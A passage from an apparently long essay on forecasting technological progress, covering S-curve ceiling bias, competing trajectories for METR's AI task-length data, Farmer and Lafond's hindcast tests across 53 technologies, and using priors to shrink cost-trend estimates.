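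Epoch AI has since fitted a separate line to the record-setting models from September 2024 onwards and found a rise of 14 points a year. The line gives 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The interval widens slowly, from 8 points in June 2026 to 10 points in January 2027, because the calculation assumes a fixed line with independent errors. The same assumption made Gordon Moore's interval too narrow, so this one shouldn't be extended to 2028.

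A forecaster with only the early part of this record would have done far worse. Ho and colleagues found that their method, applied in September 2024 to data going back beyond GPT-4, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, five record-setting models raised the index from 126.2 to 130.0, or 3 points a year. Extending that rate gives 136 for June 2026, when the actual record was 162.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but using the bottom of its 90% interval, 120.8, would raise the forecast only to 144.

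## Choosing a curve from its early part

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster knows roughly where its S-curve has to level off. Most technologies have no known ceiling. Anyone who expects solar capacity or AI task length to level off has to estimate the ceiling too, often from data that all lie far below it. In that part of the curve, S-curves with very different ceilings have almost the same values.

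### Two ceilings with almost the same early data

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve,

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0))),

where L is the ceiling, k the initial growth rate and t0 the midpoint, the time at which Q reaches half of L. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1. Ignoring the 1 leaves

Q(t) ≈ L · e^(−k·t0) · e^(kt),

which is exponential growth at rate k. The growth rate of the full curve is k · (1 − Q/L), so at 5% of the ceiling growth has slowed by only a twentieth.

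Early data can't determine the ceiling L and the midpoint t0 separately. In the approximation, they appear only in the product L · e^(−k·t0), so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint gives the same early growth.

Suppose two technologies both start at 1 unit with a growth rate of 0.40, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other 10,000. A forecaster has data for years 0 to 10.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
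|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| 12 | 108 | 120 | 122 |
| 20 | 749 | 2,296 | 2,981 |
| 30 | 994 | 9,421 | 162,755 |

In year 10 the two S-curves differ by 5%. Lowering the second curve's growth rate to 0.396 and raising its starting value by 1% keeps them within 2% of each other for all ten years. The noise in real data is much larger than these differences. The average growth rates of the two original curves differ by 0.005 a year, while a drift estimated from ten yearly changes as volatile as those in solar prices has a standard error of 0.047.

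### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) tested how well standard methods recover the ceiling. The thesis's first paper simulates logistic growth with a ceiling of 10,000, a growth rate of 0.3 and random deviations of about 10% in the early years. Each simulated series has 50 yearly points and stops at a chosen share of the ceiling, from 1% to 95%. Wagenvoort generated 10,000 series for each stopping point and fitted an S-curve to each.

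One fitting method uses log-odds, as the benchmark forecasts did, but with the share of the ceiling in place of the share of problems solved: ln(Q / (L − Q)). With the right L, these values scatter around a straight line, so the method looks for the ceiling that brings them closest to one. The other method fits the S-curve to the original numbers by least squares. These are the results for series that stop at 5% of the ceiling:

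| Method | Median estimate, as a multiple of the true ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Original numbers | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |
| Log-odds, with Wagenvoort's correction | About 1 | 0.6 to 1.25 |

The log-odds method suits these data because the simulation adds random deviations in log-odds, but its typical estimate of the ceiling is still less than half the true value. This bias disappears only when the series covers 30% to 40% of the curve. The other method is less biased, but its estimates vary hugely, and a few are so large that they pull its average forecast far above the true value.

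A ceiling that is too low also makes the midpoint too early. If L is 0.4 of its true value, t0 has to move by ln(0.4)/0.3, or about −3 years, to keep the product L · e^(−k·t0) unchanged, and this is the error Wagenvoort found. The forecasts follow the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then fall below it. Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical explanation for Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

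The bias also appeared with another S-curve shape and with other kinds of noise. Curves with different ceilings fit the early data almost equally well, which explains why the estimates vary so much. This does not by itself explain why most of them are too low, a result Wagenvoort shows by simulation. Real fits may be less reliable than these simulations suggest, because a new technology rarely has 50 yearly data points and the simulated deviations don't carry over from one year to the next. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, the estimates should vary even more.

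### Correcting the ceiling for solar power and electric cars

Wagenvoort's correction relies on the growth rate and the noise, which the log-odds method estimates fairly accurately even from early data. It fits the real series, then simulates many artificial ones with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. Fitting these the same way shows how far the estimated ceiling typically falls below the true one at each stage of growth. The correction matches the real series to a stage by how far the fitted midpoint lies ahead of the last data point. If the artificial estimates average 0.4 of the true ceiling at that stage, the correction divides the real estimate by 0.4. A final fit with the new ceiling gives the growth rate and midpoint.

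Wagenvoort applied this to solar capacity from 1975 to 2024 and to electric cars from 2010 to 2024:

| Quantity | 2024 | Corrected projection for 2030 | International Energy Agency net-zero scenario for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity, gigawatts | 1,852 | 9,035 | 6,699 |
| Electric share of new car sales | About 20% | About 70% | 65% |
| Electric share of all cars | About 5% | Over 25% | 22% |

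The solar projection requires growth of about 30% a year for six years. In 2025, the first of those years, the world added more than 500 gigawatts, or about 27% of the 2024 total, slightly below that pace. Norway provides a precedent for car sales. The electric share there rose from 22% to 80% between 2015 and 2021, though with strong government support.

Wagenvoort presents these projections as illustrations of the method, and the data do not fit its assumptions well. The estimated noise is 0.52 for solar capacity and about 0.4 for electric cars, compared with 0.1 in the main simulations. The correction was already less reliable at a noise level of 0.2, and the car series have only 15 points each.

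The correction also assumes that growth follows an S-curve without structural breaks. Processor clock speed stopped growing within a few years because chips could not shed the heat, so raising the estimated ceiling would have made a forecast from 2000 worse. Later chapters of the thesis use the histories of other technologies to narrow the range of plausible curves.

### Four curves for AI task length

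METR's data on AI task length raise the same problem, with the added possibility that growth is speeding up. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the results on METR's second task set. Moss's model jointly estimates each AI's ability and each task's difficulty, which rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Ability follows one of four curves over time. If it rises in a straight line, the time horizon grows exponentially.

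| Ability over time | Time horizon | Reaches one-month tasks, 95% interval | Reaches 125-year tasks, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Doubles every 4.3 months | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | Doubles faster and faster | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | Can speed up or slow down; speeds up in this fit | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
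| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates seem to be based on a calendar month of about 730 hours, not METR's working month of 167 hours. Moss took the 125-year threshold from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that links it to AI that can automate coding.

All four curves fit the data about equally well, but the central date for 125-year tasks is December 2029 with the quadratic and July 2032 with the straight line. The two intervals overlap by only nine months. Someone who fitted only the straight line would report an interval of a little over two years that nearly excludes the quadratic's predictions.

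Moss compared the curves using a score called ELPD-LOO, short for expected log pointwise predictive density with leave-one-out cross-validation. To calculate it, a statistician leaves out each result in turn, fits the model to the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the missing result. The score is the sum of these logarithms, and higher is better. A result given an 80% chance adds −0.22 to the score, and one given a 20% chance adds −1.61.

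The four scores differed by at most about six points. If the results were independent, that gap would favour the best curve over the worst by about 400 to 1, since e^6 is about 400. But similar AI models tend to fail the same tasks, which makes the difference between two scores much less certain. When Moss added METR's older models, the largest gap shrank to about three points.

A larger gap would still be weak evidence about 2030. Each missing result comes from an AI whose other results stay in the data, so the model only has to estimate results within a period it already covers. Curves that are similar over the past do this almost equally well, even if they soon diverge. A test of forecasting ability would have to leave out all the newest AIs and predict their results from those of the older ones.

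Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but the data left the prior for that date practically unchanged. In the longer record since 2019, none of the smooth curves fits the bend around 2024 well. The quadratic treats such a bend as part of a continuing acceleration, while two straight lines, which Moss did not fit, would treat it as a single structural break. *METR Time Horizons* takes a third view, that growth will return to its slower pace.

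Even if each curve is right, its interval in the table is too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the model treats the human completion times as exactly known. The forecasts also extrapolate in task length, not only in time. No task in METR (2026) was longer than 30 hours, so a 125-year task, at 2,000 working hours a year, is more than 8,000 times as long as any in the set.

### The competing hypothesis of February 2026

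Moss treated a ceiling as one possibility among four, but Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Kwa and colleagues had reported that a logistic fit put the midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

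A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The leading models released just before and after the midpoint date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Seven weeks before the paper came out, METR had published a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though with an interval wide enough to include that ceiling. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra reported that even the bottom of its interval was 5.3 hours. The best public model reached 27 hours in November, on newer tasks.

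This curve had fitted the past much better than METR's exponential. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's, or a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But measuring errors in minutes gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 20% error on GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes counts about 1,200 times as much as a 20% error on GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so equal percentage errors counted equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that they tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

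Their second model gives a reason why growth might level off. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the gains from training them to reason step by step:

horizon = γ1 · base · (1 + γ2 · reasoning),

where γ1 and γ2 are constants estimated from the data. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

Multiplying S-curves can produce a long stretch of nearly exponential growth. Suppose two technologies each contribute 0.5 to the yearly growth rate of their product. The product grows at a rate of 1.0 until the first technology levels off, then at 0.5, and stops growing when the second levels off. If a third technology takes off as the first slows, the total rate can stay at 1.0. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of technologies with evenly spaced midpoints. They conclude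 that extending METR's exponential implicitly means predicting further breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and that past horizons can't show whether these will happen.

The two-part model projected about the same horizons as METR's exponential until early July 2026, followed by a plateau. At its midpoint, reasoning could at most double the horizon again, and base ability had little left to add. METR's seven-month line gives about 4 hours 40 minutes for June 2026, so the plateau would have been at roughly ten hours. The horizon measured in November was well above that, and would still be above it if the new tasks had doubled the measurement.

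Both curves therefore put the slowdown too early. Ge and colleagues had offered them as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, and they were right that the data could not rule out a plateau. But the data were also too limited to support their estimate of when the plateau would come. METR does not fit a logistic curve for the same reason, noting that small differences in early data can lead to "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings.

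### The case for growth that keeps speeding up

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth starts from an AI that could do everything people can do. It would complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI arrives on some finite date, growth must become faster than exponential before then. One of the main researchers behind the time horizon, writing for METR (2026) in January, called this a good argument. It holds only if such an AI arrives, and it doesn't show when the acceleration would start.

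The usual way to model this is to let each doubling take a fixed percentage less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months:

| Each further doubling takes | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 10.8 months | 26 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 40 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 13.2 months | 64 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in the time ordinary exponential growth needs for ten doublings. Yet after about a year, the three cases are less than two and a half months apart. According to METR's note, the error bars on a horizon have typically been a factor of two each way, which is one doubling, or four months of growth, so a year of new data would hardly separate these cases.

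The AI Futures Project's forecasting model has a parameter of this kind, called the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor". According to the METR note, changing it can move the predicted date of the first AI able to automate coding between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data on its value.

A second argument is that AI now helps build better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, for the AI Futures Project) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If better models speed up research and that research produces still better models, the growth rate rises. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI researchers that surpass the best human ones to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately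 slow down.

METR's doubling time has gradually shortened from about seven months to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported, which fits this account. But a single break in 2024 could also look gradual, because an estimate that includes some older models mixes the rates from before and after the break. A one-time doubling of the pace of research would give a steeper exponential with a constant doubling time. The feedback argument needs evidence that the speed-up is itself growing, which a single estimate for one company can't provide.

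### Averaging over curves and shortening the lead time

When the data can't choose a curve, a forecaster can use several. For each future date, one takes the probability under each curve that the technology will have reached the threshold, and averages those probabilities using weights. The variance of the resulting date has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the curves + variance between their central dates.

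If Moss's straight line and quadratic are weighted equally, the combined 95% interval for 125-year tasks runs from about autumn 2028 to mid-2033. That is almost five years, compared with 28 months for the straight line alone. Nearly three-quarters of the combined variance comes from not knowing which curve to use. The two curves' separate intervals correspond to standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months, so the average variance within the curves is about 88. Their central dates are 31 months apart, so each is 15.5 months from the average, which adds 15.5², or about 240, to the variance.

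The weights remain a judgement. Moss writes that "your priors rule here", and gives the example of someone who believes in faster-than-exponential growth and splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. The two curves' central dates are only six months apart, but they agree partly because both curves speed up.

A forecaster who includes the saturating curve cannot give an ordinary interval for the date, because that curve almost never reaches the threshold. The forecaster can instead report the probability of reaching it by a given date. With a 20% weight on the saturating curve and 40% each on the straight line and the quadratic, the chance of reaching 125-year tasks is about a third by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2033. The other 20% is the chance that growth levels off first. Readers who disagree with these weights can recalculate with their own.

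Averaging shows the uncertainty, but only forecasting less far ahead reduces it. For one-month tasks, Moss's straight line and quadratic give central dates 10 months apart instead of 31. The two made-up technologies at the start of this section differ by 11% two years after the data end, and by a factor of three after ten years. It therefore helps to plot all the plausible curves, find when they separate, and make firm plans only up to then. Ge and colleagues' two-part model separated from METR's exponential in July 2026, five months after they published it, and by November new measurements had ruled out the plateau it predicted.

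## Thousands of test forecasts across 53 technologies

Transistors, genome sequencing and AI benchmarks are well known because their trends either held for a surprisingly long time or broke dramatically, so they can't show how an ordinary extrapolation turns out. Farmer and Lafond ran a fairer test. They took 53 technologies with usable records, made every forecast those records allowed, and compared the 8,212 forecasts with what followed. After one correction, their error bars were about right. But only 684 of the forecasts start from the first six years of a series, so the test covers forecasts from short records much better than forecasts for young technologies.

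### One hindcast, step by step

Farmer and Lafond start with only the first six years of a cost series and estimate the drift and volatility from the five yearly changes. They extend the drift to forecast the cost in every later year of the series. For each forecast, they divide the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs by the estimated volatility. They then move the six-year window forward one year and repeat.

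Their genome series begins in 2001, so its first forecasts use the same six costs, through October 2006, as the sequencing forecast described earlier. Apart from an adjustment for inflation, that forecast's errors were 0.3 times the volatility after one year, 13 times after two and 25 times after five. If the volatility is known and shocks are independent, the typical error after τ years is √(τ + τ²/m) times the volatility, or 1.1, 1.7 and 3.2 times for those three periods.

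A series of T years gives (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, so genome sequencing has 28 and solar modules have 406. Most of the analysis uses the 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

Dividing the forecast errors by each technology's volatility puts steady and erratic technologies on one scale, but the test then measures whether the error bars were the right width, not whether the forecasts were close.

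### Errors twice as large as independent shocks would give

The mean squared error grew with lead time τ roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts. But it was about twice what the formula gives for independent shocks, a gap far too big to be due to chance.

Farmer and Lafond closed the gap by letting each shock carry over into the following year:

yearly change = μ + v(t) + θ · v(t−1),

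where v(t) is the new shock in year t and θ is the share of last year's shock that returns. With θ at 0.63, a cost that falls 10% more than expected one year tends to fall about 6% more than expected the next. The correlation between neighbouring changes is θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45.

Correlation keeps future shocks from cancelling, and it also makes five neighbouring changes more alike than five unrelated ones would be, so the technology looks less volatile than it is. At a θ of 0.63, the estimated variance is on average 18% too low.

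To find this value, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with different values of θ and chose the one whose errors best matched the real ones. That single value fitted the errors at all 20 lead times reasonably well, which they note was far from guaranteed. The real errors also followed the predicted Student's t distribution, and about a fifth of the simulated datasets deviated from it more than the real data did.

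The cost series suggest a much weaker correlation. The average θ was 0.27 after eight implausible estimates were excluded. Yearly averaging alone would produce the same θ, because it would give neighbouring changes a correlation of 0.25. A weighted average θ of 0.25 predicted errors that were too small at lead times of one to six years, and Farmer and Lafond rejected it when they compared the whole distribution of errors.

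The higher value may therefore reflect something else the model leaves out, such as drifts that change over time. Farmer and Lafond could not establish whether their model was correctly specified, and thought that a single θ for all technologies was probably wrong. In a later paper with five others, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, they found that the best-matching value shifted with the sample length and the longest lead time. That paper's solar forecast used 0.23 instead of 0.63.

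The choice of θ moderately affects the error factor but hardly changes the central forecast. For the six made-up prices at the start, the ten-year error factor is 9.8 with independent shocks, about 14 with a θ of 0.25 and about 19 with 0.63. When Farmer and Lafond tried using the correlation to improve their forecasts, the errors fell by only a few percent even one year ahead.

Error bars of the right width can still be very wide. With a θ of 0.63 and a trend fitted to five yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error in a ten-year forecast is about seven times the volatility. One standard deviation is then a factor of 1.15 for milk, 2.9 for solar modules and 5.5 for transistors.

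### Longer samples and longer lead times

Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with sample lengths of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes. The errors kept shrinking as the samples got longer, about as fast as the formula predicts for a drift that never changes. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have skewed the forecasts and the errors would have stopped shrinking. This is the best evidence for using the whole record, although forecasts of AI task length were worse when fitted to the longer record.

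However, the forecasts themselves improve less than the normalised errors do. For a ten-year forecast with independent shocks, the expected squared normalised error falls from 105 with four changes to 19 with sixteen. Much of that drop comes from a better estimate of the volatility, by which every error is divided. The variance of the forecast error itself falls only by about half, from 35K² to 16K². The longer samples also come from a different group of technologies, because only 20 of the 53 series are long enough for the test with sixteen changes.

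At long lead times, costs tended to be higher than forecast, which means that progress was slower. Up to 11 years ahead, Farmer and Lafond could not distinguish this bias from zero. Beyond that they found evidence for it, but from far fewer technologies. The series lengths that they list give these counts for forecasts from five yearly changes:

| Lead time | Technologies | Forecasts | Share from American milk |
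|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 684 | 11% |
| 5 years | 48 | 477 | 14% |
| 10 years | 26 | 278 | 23% |
| 20 years | 9 | 121 | 45% |

Milk supplies a third of all 8,212 forecasts because it has 79 years of data, more than twice as many as solar modules, and the number of forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length. Farmer and Lafond checked that the results stayed qualitatively the same when they gave each technology equal weight and when they included lead times of up to 73 years. But equal weighting doesn't increase the number of technologies in the last row of the table, so the apparent slowdown after 11 years could reflect a general tendency or just a few old products. In the comparison of expert surveys and models for six energy technologies, almost all the errors went the other way, with progress faster than forecast.

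### Nuclear power and twelve other omissions

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their full records showed no statistically significant fall in cost. A forecaster partway through a record could not have known what the full record would show. If a cost falls for ten years and then rises for ten, its average change is close to zero, so the technology is dropped. The test then leaves out the large error that anyone extrapolating the fall after ten years would have made.

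Nuclear power was one of the 13. It is about as old as practical solar power. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells first powered a satellite in 1958. By 2013 the price of solar cells had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States varied widely between plants but generally rose by a factor of two or three, according to Farmer and Lafond. Experts failed to forecast this rise for decades.

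The nuclear series has 20 yearly costs, with a drift of +0.13 and a volatility of 0.22. The drift is 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the upward trend in cost is statistically significant. A drift of 0.13 would raise the cost twelvefold over the series, much more than the two- or threefold rise in the general description. However, the drift depends only on the first and last costs, which may be poor guides to the overall trend because the plants vary so much.

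Some omitted technologies did get cheaper, but too irregularly to pass. The cost of Brazilian ethanol fell about 5% a year over 25 years, as fast as that of geothermal electricity, but with about ten times the volatility.

The 13 technologies would have added 1,717 forecasts, an increase of about a fifth. It isn't clear that they would have made the error bars look worse. A volatile series has larger errors, but Farmer and Lafond divide them by a larger volatility, and a steady rise in cost can be as easy to extrapolate as a steady fall. The rule does remove evidence about how often an early fall in cost doesn't last, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to invest in a new technology.

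Farmer and Lafond say they wanted to study technologies that were improving. They also note that the remaining data contain several clear structural breaks, so the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. They repeated the test 10,000 times, each time removing about half of the technologies at random, and the errors still grew with lead time in the same way. But every trial drew on the 53 technologies that had already been selected, so this doesn't show how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

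### How many separate tests?

The forecasts are far from independent. Two ten-year forecasts for the same technology, made a year apart, share four of the five changes used to fit them and nine of the ten years being forecast. An unexpected jump in cost causes errors in all the forecasts that span it.

A ten-year forecast from five yearly changes spans 15 yearly changes in all. Dividing the series into separate stretches of that length leaves at most 35 ten-year forecasts that share no data, five of them for milk, compared with the 278 in the table.

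Farmer and Lafond allowed for this overlap when testing statistical significance. They simulated complete datasets with the same series lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, and ran the same overlapping forecasts on each. The spread of the simulated results shows how far the real results could differ from the formula by chance. That spread is much wider than it would be if the 6,391 forecasts were independent, but they could still clearly reject a θ of zero.

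However, the simulations draw each technology's shocks separately, and real technologies can share them. Of the 53 series, 39 are chemicals or metals, whose producers faced the same energy prices and business cycles. Many of these series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so their data end before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the cost of making many plastics and other chemicals. A test that included the years after the shock might have found larger errors, and many of them would have occurred at the same time.

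### Short records of old products

A technology can enter such a database only if somebody recorded its costs for long enough. For a similar collection, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, required at least ten years of cost and production data without gaps, so a product abandoned after four years could not qualify. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* acknowledges a related "strong sample bias" because its series come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish one for a product that never got cheaper.

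The tests therefore measure forecast errors for technologies that survived, but someone forecasting a new technology doesn't know whether it will survive. A technology's failure doesn't appear as a large error in these data, because its series ends or never enters the database.

Most of the hindcasts use six years of data, or five yearly changes, from the middle of a long record, so they don't test forecasts made when a product was new. The 684 forecasts that use the first six years of a series are 8% of the total, and some of these are for milk, beer and aluminium, which were hardly new when their series began. Farmer and Lafond combined these forecasts with the rest, so their results don't show whether forecasts from the earliest data did worse.

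There is some reason to expect they would. Tankwa (2026) warns in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that overconfident curve fitting is a particular danger for technologies still in their formative phase. The genome forecast from 2006 used the first six years of its series and missed by far more than the formula allowed.

### Knowing more than the date

Extrapolating costs over time ignores almost everything about a technology, so a richer model might do better. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on 62 technologies. The formulas included Wright's law and a constant yearly percentage change, which they call Moore's law. The others used annual production, cumulative production from the year before, or a combination of two variables. At each past date, they fitted every formula to all the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

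Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. This is typical of overfitting, in which a model with more adjustable parameters fits accidental features of a short record. The formula that combined annual with cumulative production also did worse at long lead times.

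Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so knowing whether a technology is one of the steady ones would help a forecaster more than choosing the best formula.

The test even gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying it with the actual production of later years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* gave it the same advantage in a test on 51 technologies, using random-walk versions of both laws, and still found it only slightly better. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too.

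As in the early solar data, steady growth in production makes the two laws hard to tell apart, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly than yearly production. If yearly production grows at a rate g with volatility s, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately

s · √tanh(g/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to g/2 when g is small. For production that grows 10% a year with a volatility of 0.10, this gives only 0.02. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database has too few technologies with irregular production growth to separate the two laws.

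A newer test found a similar problem with extra information. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) used two models to predict whether the best available level of a technical capability would advance in a given year. One model used four measures of the capability's past advances, and the other added twenty measures of the products on the market. Each made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023. The model with the extra measures was less accurate in most years, and the advances it gave a high probability happened less often than it predicted.

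### S-curves from canals to mobile phones

Tests of cost forecasts don't show how well one can predict the spread of a technology. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making forecasts from past dates for 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones, using several kinds of S-curve. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve performed best. It is a more flexible version of the logistic curve that can slow down earlier or later in its growth.

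Its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they were made decades ahead and the technology had reached only 5% of its final level. That is much better than the simulations in the previous section would suggest. In those, logistic curves fitted in log-odds at the same stage typically put the ceiling at less than half its true value.

But all 120 technologies were mature, so the researchers knew each had grown along most of an S-curve. A forecaster who believes a technology is at 5% of its final level can't be sure it won't stall there. Reaching 5% can also take decades, so a forecast from that stage may rest on many data points.

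Even when the typical error is a factor of two, some errors can be much larger. Wagenvoort and colleagues' median forecast is that solar panels will supply about 85 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. Their 90% prediction interval runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a 16-fold range.

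## Priors: borrowing evidence from other technologies

Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies to check the width of their error bars, but they estimated the drift and volatility for each forecast from that technology's record alone. A forecaster can also use data from other technologies to adjust the forecast itself. This matters most when the record is short, because five or six prices leave the slope very uncertain. But it can also make a forecast worse. For example, a prior based on chemicals and metals would have cut a forecast of 50,000 components per chip for 1975 to fewer than 200.

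### Averaging a slope with a prior

Suppose a forecaster believes, before seeing any prices, that a new technology's drift is probably close to c, the average drift of comparable technologies. The standard deviation of their drifts, s, indicates how close. The technology's own record, with m yearly changes and volatility K, then gives an estimated drift d. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

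combined drift = (d · m/K² + c · 1/s²) / (m/K² + 1/s²).

The weights m/K² and 1/s² are precisions, meaning one divided by a variance. A short record (small m) or a noisy one (large K) has low precision, so its slope moves further toward c. Statisticians call this pull toward the average "shrinkage".

Multiplying the top and bottom by K² gives a version that is easier to read:

combined drift = (m · d + q · c) / (m + q), where q = K²/s².

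The prior therefore counts as q extra years of data. The variance of the forecast error becomes K² · (τ + τ²/(m + q)), which is the earlier formula with m + q in place of m.

How useful a prior is depends on how similar the comparison technologies are to each other. In Farmer and Lafond's data, 48 of the 53 technologies improved slowly, with drifts between −0.01 and −0.12 (mean −0.062, standard deviation 0.028). The other five (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) had drifts from −0.36 to −0.84.

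For the made-up device with six prices, d was −0.10 and K was 0.15. If the forecaster is confident that the device belongs with the 48 slower technologies, q is 28, so the prior far outweighs the device's five yearly changes. The combined drift is −0.068, and the ten-year forecast rises from $22 to $31. The 95% interval shrinks from a factor of 9.8 either way to a factor of 2.9 if the forecaster also treats the volatility as known. Treating the volatility as known would reduce the factor to 5.0 even without the prior.

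With all 53 technologies as the prior, s is 0.154, q is only about 1, and the device's drift stays at −0.10. A very mixed group provides hardly any information about a technology with a volatility of 0.15.

### Faster technologies are more volatile

Other technologies can also supply the volatility, which a few calm years can make look far too low. Farmer and Lafond found that

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 · r,

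where r is the yearly rate of improvement, or the drift without its minus sign. This line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility among the 53 technologies. They knew of no reason to expect it in advance. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

In 1980, the relation would have been a useful warning that solar panel prices might be more volatile than they seemed. Prices had fallen at a rate of 0.26, with a measured volatility of only 0.08. For that rate, the relation gives a volatility of about 0.22. The volatility measured over the full record to 2013 was 0.15.

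However, the strong fit depends heavily on the five fast technologies. A line through the other 48 has almost the same slope, 0.70 instead of 0.76, but accounts for only 37% of the variation. Leaving out DNA sequencing alone lowers the slope to 0.57. Farmer and Lafond's selection rule probably also strengthens the relation, because it removed technologies that improved slowly and erratically, such as Brazilian ethanol.

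The expected error in Moore's 1965 forecast depends heavily on the choice of volatility, K. With six yearly steps and a ten-year lead, the standard deviation of the error is K · √(10 + 100/6), or 5.16 times K.

| Source of the volatility | K | Two standard deviations: factor either way | Chance of a forecast within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transistors | 0.24 | 12 | About 4 in 10 |
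| Relation, fitted without DNA sequencing | 0.43 | 85 | About 1 in 4 |
| Relation, as published | 0.55 | 290 | About 2 in 10 |

So Moore's success, an outcome of about half his forecast, was either quite likely or rather lucky, depending on the volatility assumed. The lower volatility seems more plausible. Moore's own points give 0.18, and the four hardware technologies show no sign that those that improve faster are more volatile. For example, transistors improved faster than DRAM but had a lower volatility, 0.24 compared with 0.38.

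All three values rely on data from after 1965, so Moore could not have used them. They also describe costs, while Moore counted components on the most advanced chips, and costs and component counts may not fluctuate equally.

Borrowing a volatility can narrow an interval as well as widen it. With K at 0.24, the interval for 1975 runs from about 4,200 to 600,000 components. The interval based on Moore's own points ran from 2,700 to 950,000. It was wider despite using a lower volatility because that volatility came from only four changes, while the transistor cost series has 38 years of data.

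### Which technologies are comparable?

Moore's slope was 0.68 a year, and extending it as a random walk gives 50,000 components per chip in 1975. The next table shows the slope after shrinking it toward the averages of different groups of technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. This treats growth in components per chip as an equal fall in cost, which is only roughly right.

| Comparison technologies | Their average rate | Combined rate, K = 0.24 | Forecast for 1975, K = 0.24 | Forecast for 1975, K = 0.55 |
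|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.68 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Four hardware technologies | 0.47 | 0.57 | 17,000 | 8,800 |
| All 53 technologies | 0.11 | 0.51 | 9,800 | 1,050 |
| 39 chemicals and metals | 0.06 | 0.11 | 175 | 120 |

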